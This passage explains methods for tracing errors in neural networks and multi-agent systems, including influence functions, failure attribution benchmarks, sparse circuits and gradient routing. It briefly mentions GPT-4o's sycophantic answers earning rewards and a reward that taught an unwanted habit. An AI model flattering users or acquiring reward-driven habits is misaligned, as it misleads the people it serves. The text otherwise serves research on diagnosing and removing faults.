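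The gradient ∇*L*(*z*) lists the derivatives of the loss on *z* with respect to all the weights, and backpropagation computes it. The Hessian *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Multiplying *H*⁻¹ by ∇*L*(*z*) and dividing by the number of training examples estimates how much the final weights would change if *z* were left out of training. Multiplying that result by ∇*L*(*z*′)ᵀ gives the estimated change in the loss on *z*′. A positive influence means the model would predict *z*′ less well without *z*.

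Suppose a model has one weight *θ* and the training examples 4, 4, 4 and 8. If the loss on each is ½(*θ* − *z*)², training sets *θ* to their average, 5, and *H* is 1. The derivative for the example 8 is −3, so the formula predicts that removing it will change *θ* by −3/4. Retraining on the other examples gives *θ* = 4, a change of −1. The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of all four examples when only three remain.

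Larger models have the same problem. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) reports that the influence function formula tends to underestimate the effect of removing data even in logistic regression, a simple type of classifier, especially when the model has many weights relative to the number of examples. The paper proposes a rescaled version that predicts this effect considerably better with little extra computation.

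The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens in deep networks. The Hessian of a model with seven billion weights would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

### How well the predictions match retraining

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the Hessian by working backwards through every step of a training run. It calculates how the final answer would have changed if each training example had counted slightly more or less. Adding up these sensitivities for a group of examples predicts the effect of removing the group.

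To test the predictions, the researchers removed random sets of training examples, retrained the model on the rest, and calculated the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses. A score of 1 means the method ranked all the retrained models correctly by loss. With 1 per cent of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 on an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, it scored 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

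The main drawback is that explaining one answer takes three to five times as much computation as the training run. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce this computation by measuring weighted combinations of many answers in each backward pass, then estimating the influences on each answer from the results. The table compares their method with MAGIC at predicting the effect of removals on 500 answers.

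| Model | Backward passes | Score, 1% of data removed | Score, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 500 (MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Image classifier | 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Small language model | 500 (MAGIC) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Small language model | 100 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

A fifth of the computation therefore gives about half of the accuracy. The nearly perfect scores also come from favourable conditions. Each retrained model started from the same weights and saw the data in the same order. For the language models, the researchers traced only the fine-tuning, which used 2,048 examples in Chen and colleagues' experiment. They also removed examples at random. An engineer investigating goblins would want to remove every example that mentions them, and the effect of such a concentrated change may be harder to predict.

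Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find the training examples that taught a model a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others on the same text without the sentences that showed the pattern or supported the fact. They kept the test cases that the models trained on the full text got right and the others got wrong, and checked how many of the ten most influential sentences were among those removed.

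The best method found up to 86 per cent for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30 per cent for reflexives such as "himself". A standard word-matching search formula found the reflexives every time. For facts, the figure was at most 35 per cent. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66 per cent of the sentences that one method ranked highest mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, such as Paris but not France.

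A ranking may still be correct when the figure is low. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it may help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Still, a low figure means that an engineer looking for the source of a false statement will have to read many sentences that do not make that statement.

### Bugs in the training program

Sometimes the fault is in the program that trains the network. Software engineers have built tools to find such faults. *DeepLocalize* (Wardat, Le and Rajan, 2021) presents one and tests it on 40 faulty programs from Stack Overflow and GitHub. The tool records the values that pass between layers and the updates to the weights during training. Warning signs include weights that stop changing, a loss that starts to rise, and results that are not valid numbers.

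In one program, the developer had used a loss unsuited to classification and left out the nonlinear functions in two layers. The tool reported a fault after 0.14 seconds and named a layer and the backward pass. The developer could use this to trace the fault back to the loss. Across the 40 programs, the tool detected 34 faults and located 21. The best built-in check in Keras, a popular library for building networks, detected 32 and located none. *Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* (2026) describes a later tool, DeepDiagnosis, which checks for eight kinds of error and suggests a repair for each.

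These tools detect faults in training, but a network can give wrong answers even when its training went well. Wardat and colleagues point out that a misclassified example need not indicate a bug, because no network is guaranteed to classify everything correctly. When Llama3-8B gets a subtraction wrong, its training record may contain nothing abnormal for such a tool to report. The tools would probably have found no fault in the training of the sycophantic GPT-4o either, since its flattering answers were earning the rewards that OpenAI had chosen.

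## Dividing the work among several networks or agents

Anthropic's engineers separated Claude's overlapping faults partly by rolling back one change at a time. Engineers could similarly replace one network at a time in a system built from several, and the networks might also correct one another's mistakes. Recent experiments only partly support these ideas, because language models tend to get the same questions wrong, and when several models fail at a shared task, even experts can disagree about which one caused the failure.

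### A vote among different networks

In a 2023 viewpoint in Communications of the ACM, Jeff Johnson and Daniel Bullock proposed replacing a single network with several that differ widely in structure and speed. All receive the same input, and an executive system weights their outputs and combines them into one decision. Fast networks that use few resources can make a rough assessment for slower ones to refine. When confidence is low, the executive system gathers more data, for example from a sensor that is normally switched off. They modeled the design on the animal brain, where distinct structures process the same image in different ways.

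Suppose three networks each misclassify 10 per cent of images, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Voting therefore lowers the error rate from 10 to 2.8 per cent, but the rate stays at 10 per cent if the three networks always fail on the same images. So Johnson and Bullock ask for networks with "uncorrelated failure modes", and warn that training one type of network several times from different starting weights would not improve decisions much. The proposal also assumes that the networks' confidence is a reliable guide to when the executive should look again.

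### Models that fail on the same questions

The errors of current language models are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one collection of tests and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they often gave the same answer, and more accurate models did so more often. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both missed, although neither company has announced any connection.

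Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much such overlap costs a panel. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *φ*, they are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

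independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.18 votes, and no number of extra judges with the same correlation could raise it above 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for its best member and about 94 per cent for a simulated panel with independent errors. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. Established methods of weighting the judges closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the real and simulated panels, even when the weights were set using the right answers. People disagree about many of the items, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

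An executive can also choose one model for each question instead of taking a vote. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that if *β* is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, a system that selects one of their answers can be right on at most 1 − *β* of the questions. Across 67 models from 21 providers, *β* was 5.2 per cent on a set of mathematics problems, which gives a ceiling of 94.8 per cent. The estimate rests on only 17 problems that every model missed.

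The correlation between pairs of models does not determine this ceiling. In both cases below, each model gets two of four questions wrong, and each pair of models has one of those questions in common, the number expected if their errors were independent.

| | Wrong: model A | Wrong: model B | Wrong: model C | Majority is right on | A perfect selector is right on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
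| Case 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

In the second case, the ceiling is 100 per cent but a majority vote scores only 25, so the result depends on knowing which model to trust. This is hard to tell from the question alone. In a pool of 15 models, the best one answered 92.3 per cent of a mixed set of questions correctly, and a perfect selector would have reached 96.7. Chen tried four automatic selectors, and the most successful closed about 9 per cent of that gap, which could be chance. A language model used as the selector always chose the model that was best overall.

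Using models from different families helps less than the fall in correlation suggests. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the rate is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two agents check the same claims and each accepts 10 per cent of the false ones. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, 4.2 per cent of false claims are accepted by both. Replacing one agent with an equally accurate but more independent one, which lowers the correlation to 0.26, reduces this to 3.3 per cent. But if the replacement accepts 15 per cent of false claims, the shared error rate is 4.3 per cent and the advantage disappears.

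Gorbett and colleagues measured the two correlations in this example, within and across model families, using probes on 15 open models. Pairing models from different families lowered shared errors from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with one type of probe and raised them from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent with another.

Johnson and Bullock wanted networks with very different structures, so these experiments do not refute them. Most language models are transformers trained on similar text, whichever company makes them. Even among these models, diversity has some value, since Chen found that a diverse group beat a more correlated one of equal quality. But different training data alone does not guarantee independent errors, since the same adversarial image can fool networks trained on separate data.

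### When agreement looks like confidence

An executive that relies on agreement among networks or agents will miss many of the errors they share. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time.

Logical checks can reveal some shared errors without anyone knowing the right answer. A model that accepts both "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72" must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both statements, they share an error. But if both models accept only the false statement, their answers are consistent and the check doesn't detect the error.

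Gorbett and colleagues also trained detectors to take the claims that two models had accepted and rank them by how likely they were to be false. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best detector scored 0.82 on familiar types of claim, and a simpler measure based on the probes' confidence scored 0.77. On new datasets, scores fell to between 0.64 and 0.66. Confidence is therefore useful, but an executive would benefit from it most on unfamiliar material, where it is least reliable.

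Johnson and Bullock recognise that a confident classification can be wrong, as when a shopkeeper is sure that a customer's banknote is genuine until the bank rejects it. They propose adding a stage that learns from such consequences when to distrust a confident classification. This stage needs feedback to learn, so it will still miss the first few errors.

### The decisive error

In a multi-agent system, several language models with different roles work on one task and send one another messages in ordinary text. For example, a planner may instruct a searcher, and a checker may review the result. Developers can read these messages, which makes the parts explicit, unlike groups of neurons. But *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that agents can fail silently, with an early mistake becoming visible only many steps later. It also cites evidence that a poor plan can do more harm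 than no plan, and that coordination failures are as damaging as individual models' mistakes.

Shaokun Zhang and colleagues turned the search for such mistakes into a benchmark, Who&When, in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs, in which human experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive error. The decisive error is the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run:

decisive step = min { *i* : the run succeeds if step *i* is corrected }

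The experts judged this by reading the logs, without running the corrected versions. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table that listed *Demon Slayer* tenth and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. At step 16, another agent put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten instead of *Demon Slayer*. At step 19, the system answered five instead of six. The decisive error was at step 16, three steps before the failure became visible, because the table already contained the right information.

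### One failure with three explanations

When a system of agents gives a wrong answer, any of several corrections would often have prevented it. Suppose a user asks how many people live in the country of Georgia (about 3.7 million). The planner tells the searcher to find "the population of Georgia", and the searcher returns about 11 million, the figure for the American state. The checker is supposed to compare the result with the user's question, but approves it.

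| Imagined correction | What would follow | Agent to blame |
|---|---|---|
| The planner specifies the country | The searcher finds the right figure | Planner |
| The searcher reads the user's question before searching | The searcher finds the right figure | Searcher |
| The checker notices that the figure is for the state | The searcher tries again and finds the right figure | Checker |

Under the Who&When definition, the planner is at fault because its step came first. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule for its benchmark, TraceElephant. If a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, the decisive error is that agent's failure to catch it, so the checker would be at fault. An analyst who thinks short instructions are acceptable, because the searcher can see the user's question, would blame the searcher.

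As with units A and B in the ablation example, any one of the three could have prevented the failure, so Shapley shares would give each a third of the blame. But a developer deciding what to change might prevent the most failures by improving the checker, since it could also catch mistakes unrelated to the planner.

The earliest correction is also hard to identify from the log. If the searcher always uses the first result it finds, it might still return the figure for the state after a clearer instruction, and the decisive error would then be the searcher's. The only way to find out is to run the agents again with the clearer instruction, and they do not behave identically every time. If they succeed in seven runs out of ten, someone must decide whether the clearer instruction counts as a correction.

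In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much experts disagree about which steps are faulty by asking three of them to mark every faulty step in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2 per cent were marked by all three, and 56.1 per cent were marked by just one. The experts disagreed partly about strategy. One expected the agents to search the web first and faulted a step that another accepted because starting with code seemed fine.

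People agree more when they have to choose one critical error. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), at least two of three annotators agreed in 98.2 per cent of 400 runs on one type of task and 91.9 per cent of 86 longer programming runs. The choice of critical error is therefore not arbitrary, but it depends on the rule for choosing among several real mistakes.

### How accurately models find the error

When Who&When appeared, the best automatic method identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of runs, but the best score for the exact step was 14.2 per cent. Newer methods trace how information moves between steps. Deng and colleagues' DeFA first maps which steps use the results of earlier ones. It then lists suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and what it affected, and asks a language model which correction would have made the run succeed. The table compares DeFA with giving the same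 model, GLM-5.2, the whole log at once.

| Benchmark | Method | Right agent (%) | Exact step (%) | Within three steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Whole log at once | 62.5 | 17.9 | 68.5 |
| Who&When | DeFA | 72.3 | 52.7 | 71.7 |
| Who&When Pro | Whole log at once | 67.4 | 69.7 | 89.3 |
| Who&When Pro | DeFA | 85.4 | 80.3 | 95.3 |

On the original benchmark, DeFA's main advantage is in finding the exact step. The simpler method rarely finds it, though it comes within three steps almost as often as DeFA.

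Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, also look for loops, in which agents repeat an action without making progress. Their method's step accuracy was higher than the best earlier result they compared it with, by 3.45 points on hand-built systems and 4.40 points on automatically assembled ones.

The higher scores on the newer benchmark need careful interpretation. For *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) created 12,326 failures by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then injecting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the runs that the error turned from success into failure. The labels therefore have a causal basis that expert judgement lacks, but injected errors can have an artificial style.

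In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that a simple word classifier could identify the faulty step in 95 to 100 per cent of runs from two of the benchmark's systems. The classifier processed each step separately, so it could not check whether a step contradicted an earlier one. In one of the systems, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the injected error in all but one of 311 runs. Models fine-tuned on that system's labels scored nearly 100 per cent, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps.

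Models without this fine-tuning lost at most 9 points, so DeFA's result need not come from the same shortcut. On another benchmark, which method looked better depended on the type of failure. GPT-4.1 and a word classifier tied at 50.3 per cent overall, but on natural failures GPT-4.1 scored 54.5 per cent and the classifier 20.0 per cent. *LongRCA Bench* should be a more realistic test because it contains 1,140 failures that agents produced without injected errors.

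Better logs also help. Who&When records what agents wrote but not everything they received, and at least 21 per cent of its cases are too ambiguous to attribute reliably from outputs alone. TraceElephant adds the inputs and the system's design, which raised one method's accuracy at identifying the faulty step from 17 to 30 per cent. Letting the method rerun parts of the system to test corrections directly raised the average to 33.3 per cent, a smaller gain than one might expect. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) nevertheless argues for such tests.

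For broader questions, automatic diagnosis is already close to human judgement. *Verifying the Verifiers* examined whether failures on a programming benchmark came from the agent or from a defective task. An automatic judge that could run code agreed with people (0.833, where 1 is perfect agreement) almost as well as people agreed with one another (0.929). Weaker judges tended to blame the task for the agent's errors.

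Diversity among models also helps here. When In and colleagues scored how well models ranked faulty steps compared with the experts, three models from different families, each run once, did better than any one of them run three times. Shared errors probably matter less in this task because the aim is to collect several reasonable explanations rather than vote for one.

### Tests at the boundaries between agents

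When the parts of a system are explicit, a developer can run tests that would be difficult inside a network. In the Georgia example, a developer could require the searcher to return the name of the place along with its population, and a short program could reject a result for the wrong place. The developer could also keep the planner's message and rerun the task with a different model as the searcher.

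A diagnosis can also improve a system without changing its weights. Deng and colleagues gave DeFA's findings to a program that turns lessons from past runs into written instructions for agents. Accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when the program used its own analysis.

Agents are still not modules in Parnas's sense, because replacing one may disturb the next even if the new messages mean the same thing. Agents exchange ordinary language, and a language model's output can change with small changes in wording. An error can also spread through many later steps, which look faulty although they only repeat what they received. Using a separate agent as a checker does not guarantee an independent check. If the checker runs on a model similar to the searcher's, both may accept the same false result, and the log will show no disagreement.

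Attribution also stops at the agent's output. DeFA can identify the step at which an agent put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten, but not why the model skipped the row above it. To find out, an engineer would have to study the network itself with methods such as ablation and activation patching, whose results can be ambiguous.

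## Training networks with separable parts and decomposing finished ones

It is hard for an engineer to find out why an agent skipped a row of a table, because nobody designed the agent's network to have separable parts. Researchers have tried to make this easier by training networks under rules that separate their parts, or by splitting a finished network's weights into simpler pieces. These methods can make small computations readable and some abilities removable, but there is much less evidence that they make networks more robust.

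### Keeping most weights at zero

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to every entry of the residual stream, which makes it hard to follow a computation from one neuron to the next. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models in which each neuron has only a few connections. They started with dense models and, after every training step, kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

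The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. For each task they looked for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that is enough to perform it. They gave every node (a neuron, or a channel through which a component reads or writes) an on-off switch, and trained the switches to minimise

task loss + *λ* · size of the circuit

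where *λ* sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. A node that is switched off keeps its average activation. The resulting circuits had roughly a sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from the complete model severely damaged the task, so the model needed those nodes.

In one task, the model has to close a quotation with the same mark that opened it, either single or double. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP, one neuron is active for both kinds of opening mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's activity to determine which position to attend to, and copies the second neuron's value from there. That value determines the closing mark. The two neurons and the two attention channels involved have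 only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit, so a patient reader could almost trace the mechanism without knowing the task in advance.

Gao and colleagues also found a fault in a second circuit, which determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, which is less than a single bracket gives over 10. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. They could also make it fail on a simple list by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list.

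Here, reading the network helped researchers locate an error, because they could identify the averaging step that caused it before seeing the mistake. But it did not make the network less fragile. Dense models of similar ability also failed on the long lists, so the sparse model had apparently learned the same weak method in a more readable form.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. For a given total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Adding neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, but the researchers could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes this as a challenge.

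Because sparse models need so much computation, Gao and colleagues doubt that these models will ever match the most capable ones. They also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps that translate activations between them. When they changed the "which mark" channel in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to choose the wrong quotation mark. The same procedure had a weaker effect on a second task. If it works on more tasks, engineers could use a sparse model to help them understand a dense one.

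### Small circuits that misdescribe the network

A pruned circuit can perform a task differently from the complete model. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on children's stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95 per cent accuracy, while the sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. Pruning can apparently create an ability through the choice of what to remove, even if the complete model doesn't perform the task.

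Another test used sentences with two names, where the right pronoun, "him" or "her", refers to the first person. Drori pruned the model on sentences that paired a man with a woman. A circuit can succeed on these by using the first name, or by using the second and choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender. When both people had the same gender, the complete model was right 81 per cent of the time, but many of the pruned circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability, presumably because they had kept only the method that uses the second name. An engineer who studied one of these circuits would predict mistakes that the complete model does not make.

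Drori set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using zero gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. The criticism applies to the pruning, not to the sparse training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain individual weights instead of circuits, and reports far more success in sparse models than in dense ones.

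Limiting how many neurons are active may be a more efficient way to get readable networks than limiting connections. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small model on children's stories and let only the 8 most active of 8,192 neurons in each layer affect the output for a given token. A language model then described what activates a neuron and used the description to predict which new examples would activate it. Its predictions were right 86.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for a dense model with the same loss and 50 per cent for guessing.

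The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as that dense model. But according to a formula fitted to 35 models, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the loss the same. The team also trained a dense layer to imitate a sparse one, and each dense neuron mixed the work of about 150 sparse neurons. The experiment shows how compression can produce superposition, but it used a five-layer model and very simple text.

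### Deciding which weights each example may change

Another approach leaves the network dense and controls where it learns. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, changed backpropagation so that different training examples update different parts of a network. Ordinary backpropagation computes the derivative for a unit *v* by adding up the contributions from every unit *u* that *v* feeds into. Gradient routing multiplies each contribution by a mask *α*:

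routed derivative for *v* = Σ *α*(*v*, *u*) · (routed derivative for *u*) · ∂*u*/∂*v*, summed over all *u*

The developer chooses the masks for each kind of example. Setting every *α* to 1 gives ordinary training. An *α* of 0 blocks the example's update along that connection, but the network still computes its output as usual.

To remove an ability with gradient routing, the researchers add neurons to a network, direct the training updates from the relevant data to them, and then delete them. They tried this on a small model trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned trees, forests or woodland. The standard alternative, data filtering, leaves those stories out and trains from scratch. When the researchers labelled every such story, filtering was the hardest to undo with further training. When they labelled only some, gradient routing removed more of the knowledge than filtering,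 but it also made the model worse at other stories.

Cloud and colleagues attribute this to an effect they call absorption. Once the added neurons help to predict text about forests, they also help to predict unlabelled forest stories. The model then makes smaller errors on those stories, so its other weights learn less from them. In another model, they routed only the word "California" to one entry of the residual stream, and that entry also became associated with "Sacramento" and "Oregon".

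They also trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routing 20 words about virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 nats on specialist biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so they were not a separate module for virology. They repaired the model with a little ordinary text, then tried to restore its knowledge of virology with two specialist examples. The loss stayed 0.18 nats above its original level on biology text and 0.03 above on ordinary text, which correspond to increases in perplexity of about 20 per cent and 3 per cent.

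### How well routing copes with missing labels

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, moved the mask from the signals between units to the weights themselves. Their update rule for a weight *w* and a training example *z* is

*w* ← *w* − *η* · *m*(*w*, *z*) · ∂*L*(*z*)/∂*w*

They reserve some weights for the knowledge they want to remove, and treat three kinds of data differently:

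- Examples labelled for removal change only the reserved weights, so *m* is 0 for all the others.
- Examples labelled as safe pass through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- Unlabelled examples train the whole network normally.

The researchers tested this by removing Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was not labelled as Spanish. After the weights reserved for Spanish were deleted, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled amount. If the labelled Spanish had instead been filtered out before training, the model would still have learned from all 144 million unlabelled tokens.

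This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. It might keep shrinking in larger models, but all of these were small. The researchers also kept the number of reserved neurons fixed, so the reserved share of the network fell as the models grew. They also found direct evidence of absorption. With all the masks switched off, Spanish text still produced its strongest relative updates in the weights reserved for Spanish.

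In a harder test, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, where articles on medicine or chemistry also contain some biology. They measured how much further training, on text that was half biology, brought the loss on biology back to that of an ordinary model. A model treated with RMU, which corrupts a finished model's representations of unwanted text, needed 13 million tokens of biology. Their own model needed 92 million, as many as a model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. Their method also slowed the learning of general knowledge by the equivalent of 5 or 6 per cent of the training computation.

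In reinforcement learning, the labels come from whatever monitors the model's behaviour. Cloud and colleagues trained a very small agent to reach diamonds and avoid ghosts on a grid, sending what it learned about diamonds and about ghosts to different parts of the network. With labels for 5 per cent of the squares, it did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many labels. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning in a model with 8 billion parameters and to supervised fine-tuning in one with 32 billion. The updates go into adapters, small sets of added weights, while the original model stays frozen. The paper's monitors consistently miss some kinds of behaviour, which is more realistic than random errors in the labels. A developer might use this method when a reward teaches an unwanted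 habit along with the intended one, as happened with goblins when OpenAI rewarded a playful personality.

With routing, an engineer knows in advance where a broad ability or habit is likely to be, which is a great advantage over searching for it afterwards. But routing helps only with faults that someone thought to label before training. An error in arithmetic that nobody labeled would still be spread over the unreserved weights. None of these experiments tested whether routing makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its input or weights.

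### Experts chosen for efficiency

Many large language models already have separate parts called experts. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLPs instead of one large one, and a router chooses a few of them for each token:

output = Σ *gᵢ*(*x*) · *Eᵢ*(*x*), summed over the chosen experts

Here *Eᵢ* is an expert and *gᵢ* is the weight the router gives it. Most experts are not run for any one token, so the model can have many more parameters without a proportional increase in computation.

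Despite their name, experts are not required by the usual training to specialize in subjects such as law or biology. The router learns from the same prediction loss as the rest of the model, and developers commonly add a penalty that spreads tokens evenly over the experts. Suppose a layer has two experts and the text is half law and half biology. The load is perfectly even whether each expert takes one subject or half of both. Korznikov and colleagues cite evidence that the units active in such models still respond to several unrelated things.

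*Routing in Gradient Space* (2026) tries to give experts a better basis for specialising by grouping examples that would change the weights in compatible ways and sending each group to the same expert. This improved accuracy in fine-tuning on English text classification, but the paper leaves large-scale pre-training to future work. Because the groups are chosen to suit training, they may also mean little to a person.

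A model with thousands of experts across its layers can still break down when it loses a few of them. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing 3 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B made it produce repetitive, uninformative text. These experts resemble the super weight in Llama-7B because their down projections produce rare but extreme values that pass into the residual stream. Removing them also destroyed the attention sinks, whereas the sinks in Llama-7B survive the removal of the super weight. The paper found the same critical experts in versions of the Qwen model from different stages of training.

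As with the super weight, an engineer can find these experts by their extreme values, and losing them damages many abilities. Mathematical reasoning suffers especially, so an engineer who tested only mathematics might wrongly conclude that these experts specialized in it.

### Experts that engineers can detach

Developers can make experts specialize by assigning each one a subject. In 2021 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues gave each subject its own expert in every layer of a language model. Switching off a subject's experts left roughly a model that had never trained on that subject. Cloud and colleagues compared a version of this design, called DEMix, with gradient routing on the forest stories. DEMix failed whenever some of the stories lacked labels, because the expert for other stories then learned about forests too. Only one expert per layer was active at a time, so the forest expert could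 not learn from the unlabelled stories.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, keep a large shared MLP active at all times and add a small module for each restricted subject. The output of a layer is

*h*_out = *E*₁(*h*_in) + Σ *mᵢ* · *Eᵢ*(*h*_in), summed over the added modules

where *E*₁ is the shared part and *mᵢ* is 1 if module *i* is on and 0 if it is off. Labels replace the router. On virology text, for example, the shared part and the virology module produce the output together. Training always updates the module, but it updates the shared part only some of the time. On general text, training sometimes switches on a random module, so that the shared part learns to work with or without it.

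The researchers compared each model with an ordinary model trained on all the data. The score is the fraction of its training that the ordinary model had completed when it reached the same loss. In a test on children's stories, a model with its alien-encounter module on and its deadline module off scored 0.99 on stories about aliens and 0.61 on stories about deadlines. A model trained without any deadline stories scored 0.65 on them, so switching off the module worked about as well as leaving those stories out of training. The score with the module off is still far from zero because the shared part of the model learns most of what it needs from other stories.

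Roland and colleagues also trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Restoring a removed ability with a little further training was about as hard as in models trained on filtered data. When labels were incomplete, switching off a module removed the ability far more effectively than filtering did. In models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the results stayed close to those of filtering, and the difference between removed and retained abilities grew with size. One training run replaced five because the developer can produce each version by switching modules on or off.

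Of all the trained parts described so far, these come closest to true modules, because engineers can remove one with little effect on the others. Engineers can also turn a module off to test whether it was necessary for a mistake. If a wrong answer about viruses persists with the virology module off, the module was not necessary for that mistake. But a changed answer would not prove that the fault lay entirely in the module, because the shared part also learned from virology text. The test does not help with mistakes in general knowledge, because all of that knowledge is in the shared part.

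### Splitting a finished network's weights

Parameter decomposition needs no special training of the network itself. It takes the finished weights and looks for simple pieces that add up to them, such that each input needs only a few. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as

*W* = Σ *u_c v_c*ᵀ + *Δ*, summed over all pieces *c*

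Each piece is a rank-one matrix, like the change that ROME makes when it edits a fact. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which presents a newer version of the method, describes a piece as reading one direction, *v*, from the input and writing another, *u*, to the output. The pieces and the remainder *Δ* add up exactly to the original matrix. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate computations that share neurons through superposition.

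A second network estimates how important each piece is for each token, on a scale *g* from 0 to 1. A piece with *g* = 1 has to stay. If *g* = 0, it should be possible to remove the piece completely or partly without changing the model's output. The method trains the pieces and the importance estimates together to minimise

*L* = *β*₁*L*_worst + *β*₂*L*_random + *β*₃*L*_few + *β*₄*L*_rare + *β*₅*L*_remainder

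The first two terms measure how much the output changes when the method removes supposedly unimportant pieces, either in the most damaging combination it can find or at random. The next two favour pieces that are important for few tokens, and the last keeps *Δ* small. An earlier version, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), removed pieces only at random.

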